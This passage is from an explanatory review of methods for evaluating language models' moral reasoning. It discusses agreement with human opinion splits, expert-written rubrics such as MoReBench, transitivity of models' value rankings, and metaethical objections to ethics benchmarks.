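A model that always gave the same verdict on an evenly split case would have a distance of 0.5, while a coin toss would have a distance of about 0. But a coin toss would do badly on clear cases, so a tester should report the distance separately for each level of agreement.

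Models also gave a narrower range of reasons than people did. Russo and colleagues found that the ten most common values made up 81.6% of the values in the models' explanations, compared with 35.2% in people's. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' values and 5.5% of people's. Telling a model to reason from a sample of the values people use on a topic brought its verdicts much closer to people's.

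In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in newer models. They turned items from psychological questionnaires, on traits such as empathy and impulsiveness, into 2,262 situations in which a user asks for advice. Ten people chose between two actions in each situation, and 25 models answered each one 20 times. Where people split evenly, a model's answers agreed with one another more than 91% of the time on average. Answers from ten models of different families agreed at least 83% of the time, so a user who asks a second chatbot will probably get the same advice.

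The study's design exaggerates the gap somewhat. The instructions required models to commit to one action, so models could not indicate that a choice was close. Ten votes are also a small sample, so even a model that exactly matched an evenly divided population would differ from those votes by about 0.12 on average. This sampling error is too small to explain the results, since many models came close to the maximum distance of 0.5 on evenly divided cases.

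A model's answers can be wrong even when the distance is small. If 40% of a population would refuse to return a wallet to an immigrant, a model could get a perfect score by refusing in 40% of its answers. The measure treats this prejudice the same way as reasonable disagreement about the sister's move.

A model that varies its answers to match the split among people can also be a poor adviser, because two users with the same problem could get opposite advice by chance. In the wallet example, a model that always recommends delivery but adds that many people would disagree may be more helpful, although its distance would be 0.40. A tester could instead ask the model to predict how people will split, then score that prediction.

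Taubenfeld and colleagues present their comparison as a diagnostic and do not claim that an assistant should copy the population's split in opinion. Like Dickerson and colleagues, they see the opposite danger, that one model will push all its users in the same direction. They leave open what an assistant should do when people disagree.

### Scoring the reasoning

A tester can also let the model choose either action and score how it reaches its choice. Kilov and colleagues did this by having members of the public compare two responses at a time on each of the five abilities. In the new, cluttered scenarios, three models had trouble picking out the relevant features. Two of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, were also significantly worse than people at weighing those features. No model was significantly worse than people at giving reasons for the features or reaching a clear conclusion.

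The second experiment also included professional philosophers, but the judges rated their answers no better than other people's on any of the five. Philosophers may have no advantage in everyday cases, or the judges may not have recognised it. Pairwise comparison shows only which answer people prefer, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that writing style may have influenced the judges.

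A rubric, which is a list of criteria written in advance, makes the standard explicit. The largest collection is *MoReBench* (2025), by Yu Ying Chiu, Michael Lee and colleagues. It has 1,000 scenarios, many of them from DailyDilemmas, and 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for them. Each criterion has a weight from −3, for a critical fault, to +3, for a critical strength. A rubric for the wallet might contain these four:

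| Criterion | Weight | Does the answer do this? |
|---|---|---|
| Notes that the owner may miss her flight | +3 | Yes |
| Considers what a broken promise would cost the sister | +2 | No |
| Suggests trying to contact the owner first | +2 | Yes |
| Recommends taking the cash as a reward without asking | −3 | No |

The answer earns 3 + 2 for the good points it makes and 3 for the fault it avoids, so it scores 8 out of 10, or 80%. It could get the same score whether it recommended delivering the wallet or helping the sister.

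*MoReBench* tested whether its rubrics favoured either side by having experts write good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two sets of arguments had average scores of 0.53 and 0.55. This difference could easily be due to chance, though a sample this small could miss a modest bias.

The team mainly graded models' thinking traces, the text that a model produces before its final answer, though for some commercial models they had only summaries. Another language model did the grading and made a fair number of mistakes. Across 14 models, the traces satisfied an average of 81% of the criteria about avoiding harm, but only 48% of those about weighing considerations against one another. These averages come from the paper's table of results; the figure for weighing in its text is 41.5%. Avoiding faults is also easier than making good points, since an empty trace would have none of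 the listed faults.

Scores on *MoReBench* were almost unrelated to scores on tests of mathematics, coding or general knowledge. In several model families, a smaller model beat the largest one, possibly because smaller models write out more of their reasoning and so mention more of the listed points.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, dispute the pessimistic reading of these results. Lazar also worked on the study by Kilov and colleagues. He and Zhu had models write a rubric for each case, as the experts had done. Rubrics by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 84% to 89% of what the experts' rubrics contained, while the same models' open answers scored 68% to 72%. The models could therefore identify many considerations that they had left out of their answers.

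Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the experts' criteria did not follow the benchmark's instructions, which say that a criterion should describe what most good answers would include. Some combined two demands, and others insisted on a particular way of making a point. For example, a criterion might require an answer to explain "honestly" why posting the wallet is both safe and considerate, when it would be enough to consider whether to post it. After language models rewrote these criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

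GPT-5.4 was used to classify criteria as too narrow and was also one of the models tested. This could have biased the results in its favour, but its score rose by only about one point more than the average. The new criteria may also be too easy, which is a more serious problem. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0 on them, and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. It seems more likely that the revised test no longer detects differences in reasoning than that the small model reasons about as well as the large one.

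Zhu and Lazar make a stronger point when they say that nobody can call a score of 60% poor without knowing what people would score. The 30-case check gives a rough idea, with experts averaging about 0.54. That equals 77 out of 100 if the scores use the formula printed in the paper, which runs from −1 to 1, or 54 if they are simple proportions. Either way, experts writing carefully fell well short of full marks, so a model that scores 70 may not be reasoning badly.

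The three studies gave models different tasks:

| Study | What the model read | What it had to produce | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kilov and colleagues | New stories with the important facts buried in detail | The relevant features, their weights, reasons and a conclusion | Three of six models were worse than people at finding the relevant features |
| *MoReBench* | Prepared dilemmas | Its own reasoning about what to do | 48% of the criteria on weighing considerations satisfied |
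| Zhu and Lazar | The same kind of dilemmas | A list of criteria for a good answer | 84% to 89% of the experts' content covered by three leading models |

A model that can identify the considerations that usually matter can still leave some out when it answers freely and miss others that are hidden in a story. Zhu and Lazar accept that a model can write good rubrics and still fail in messier situations, so their results are compatible with those of Kilov and colleagues. They do conflict with the claim that models reason poorly about prepared dilemmas. Zhu and Lazar have shown that the wording of the criteria explains part of the low scores, but not that models weigh considerations well, because a model can list the flight and the promise without deciding which matters more.

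### Testing whether choices fit together

A tester can also check whether a model's choices are consistent, regardless of which actions it chooses. Suppose a model judges breaking a promise to be worse than letting a stranger miss a flight, and letting the stranger miss the flight to be worse than telling a white lie. It should then judge breaking the promise to be worse than telling the lie. A ranking with this property is called transitive. If the model instead judges the lie to be worse than the broken promise, its judgements form a cycle, and none of the three wrongs ranks as the least bad.

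Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested five models for this property in *Do large language models rank moral values?* They showed each model pairs of short descriptions of wrongs and asked which was morally worse. Each wrong violated one of seven principles, such as fairness or loyalty. Each model judged 12 sets of pairs, one for each combination of six severity levels and two orders of presentation, making 60 sets across the five models. The team read the probability of each answer directly from the model, so they did not need to repeat the questions.

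- In 60% of the sets, the model's choices fitted a single ranking when any probability above one half counted as a preference.
- Only 13% fitted a ranking when the model had to favour the worse wrong with a probability of at least nine-tenths.
- In 22%, the choices fitted a mixture of rankings, as they might if the model switched between several coherent points of view.

The 60% is far above chance. Seven principles form 21 pairs, and if a coin flip decided each pair, all 21 choices would fit a single ranking only about 0.24% of the time (7!/2²¹). But reversing the order of the two wrongs changed the models' ranking, or the way their choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Some of these changes were small, such as two nearly equal principles swapping places, but in one set Grok ranked physical harm as the worst wrong in the original order and the second least bad in the reverse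 order. The models had to answer without reasoning first, and their choices might be more stable if they were allowed to reason.

Averaging can hide this instability. In the table, A, B and C are three wrongs, and each figure is the probability that a model calls the first of the pair worse.

| | A worse than B | B worse than C | A worse than C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 90% | 70% | 40% |
| Set 2 | 40% | 40% | 90% |
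| Average | 65% | 55% | 65% |

The choices in each set form a cycle, but averaging them produces the ranking A, B, C. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's actual choices, four of the five models appeared to have a transitive ranking, and the four rankings were almost the same. DailyDilemmas scores can have the same problem because they combine choices from many different situations, so a score of +9.4% for truthfulness does not establish that the model has a stable priority.

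Transitivity is necessary for weighing wrongs on a single scale, but it does not show that the scale is a moral one. A program that ranked wrongs alphabetically would pass a transitivity test. Libert and colleagues, who tested whether agents' decisions survive rewording, describe such conditions as minimum requirements for alignment, not a target.

### Whether any benchmark can measure ethics

In *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025), LaCroix and Luccioni argue that no benchmark can measure whether a system is ethical. A benchmark compares a system's answers with correct ones, so a benchmark for ethics would need moral facts, and its builders would need some way of knowing them. Philosophers disagree about whether moral facts exist. Error theorists hold that all moral claims are false, and emotivists hold that such claims express feelings and are neither true nor false.

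This argument challenges the kind of claim that Aijaz, Batra and colleagues make in *Moral Compass* (2025). They collected 13,576 morally ambiguous cases from Reddit and used a language model to extract the consequences, intentions and principles involved in each. A formula multiplies these by weights for three ethical theories and adds the results to give an ethics score, and a threshold then decides the unclear cases. Users can change the weights to suit their field. In the wallet case, a higher weight for consequences might favour delivering the wallet, while a higher weight for principles might favour keeping the promise. The formula makes the weights visible but cannot show that any choice of them is correct.

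One objection to LaCroix and Luccioni is that a program can learn to recognise unicorns even though unicorns do not exist. They reply that those labels correspond to something real, namely pictures of unicorns. The nearest equivalent in ethics would be people's moral conventions, and a test based on them would measure agreement with convention.

LaCroix and Luccioni also argue that, even if moral facts exist, a system acting in the world will meet rare situations that no dataset contains, and its mistakes there may be serious. They recommend talking about values instead of ethics, because this makes researchers specify which values they mean and whose.

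Their first argument is a good objection to the claim that a high score proves a system is ethical. It is weaker as a proof that such a benchmark is impossible, since it shows that the benchmark rests on a disputed assumption, not that the assumption is false. People who reject moral facts still make moral judgements, and can agree that keeping a stranger's wallet is wrong. The argument about rare situations would apply equally to driving tests, which measure something useful without covering every emergency. It does show that no score on a fixed set of cases can guarantee good conduct in other situations.

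Defenders can answer that a benchmark measures agreement with stated values, or competence in the sense used in the Haas roadmap, without claiming that it measures ethics. How well this answer works depends on the method.

Tests of structure work best for cases with no agreed answer, because a tester can check whether a model's choices form a ranking without knowing which ranking is right. Some of these tests still make a moral assumption. Libert and colleagues acknowledge assuming that an agent should take an option that everyone concerned prefers and the rules permit, though few people would dispute this.

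Even without an agreed answer, the value scores in DailyDilemmas show which values a model favours, and the distance between distributions shows how closely it matches a particular group of people. These measures become assessments only when somebody specifies what the result should be, as Chiu and colleagues did when they compared GPT-4-turbo with OpenAI's principles. Such a comparison can show that a developer has failed by its own standard, such as a promise to protect privacy, whether or not moral facts exist.

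Rubrics are the most vulnerable to this argument. Whether an answer mentions the Sunday flight is a fact, but giving that point a weight of 3 and the sister's inconvenience a weight of 2 is a moral judgement. A rubric therefore measures competence by the standards of the people who wrote it. Its builder can let others challenge those standards by publishing every weight and saying who chose it. Users who disagree can then change the weights and see whether the models' ranking changes.
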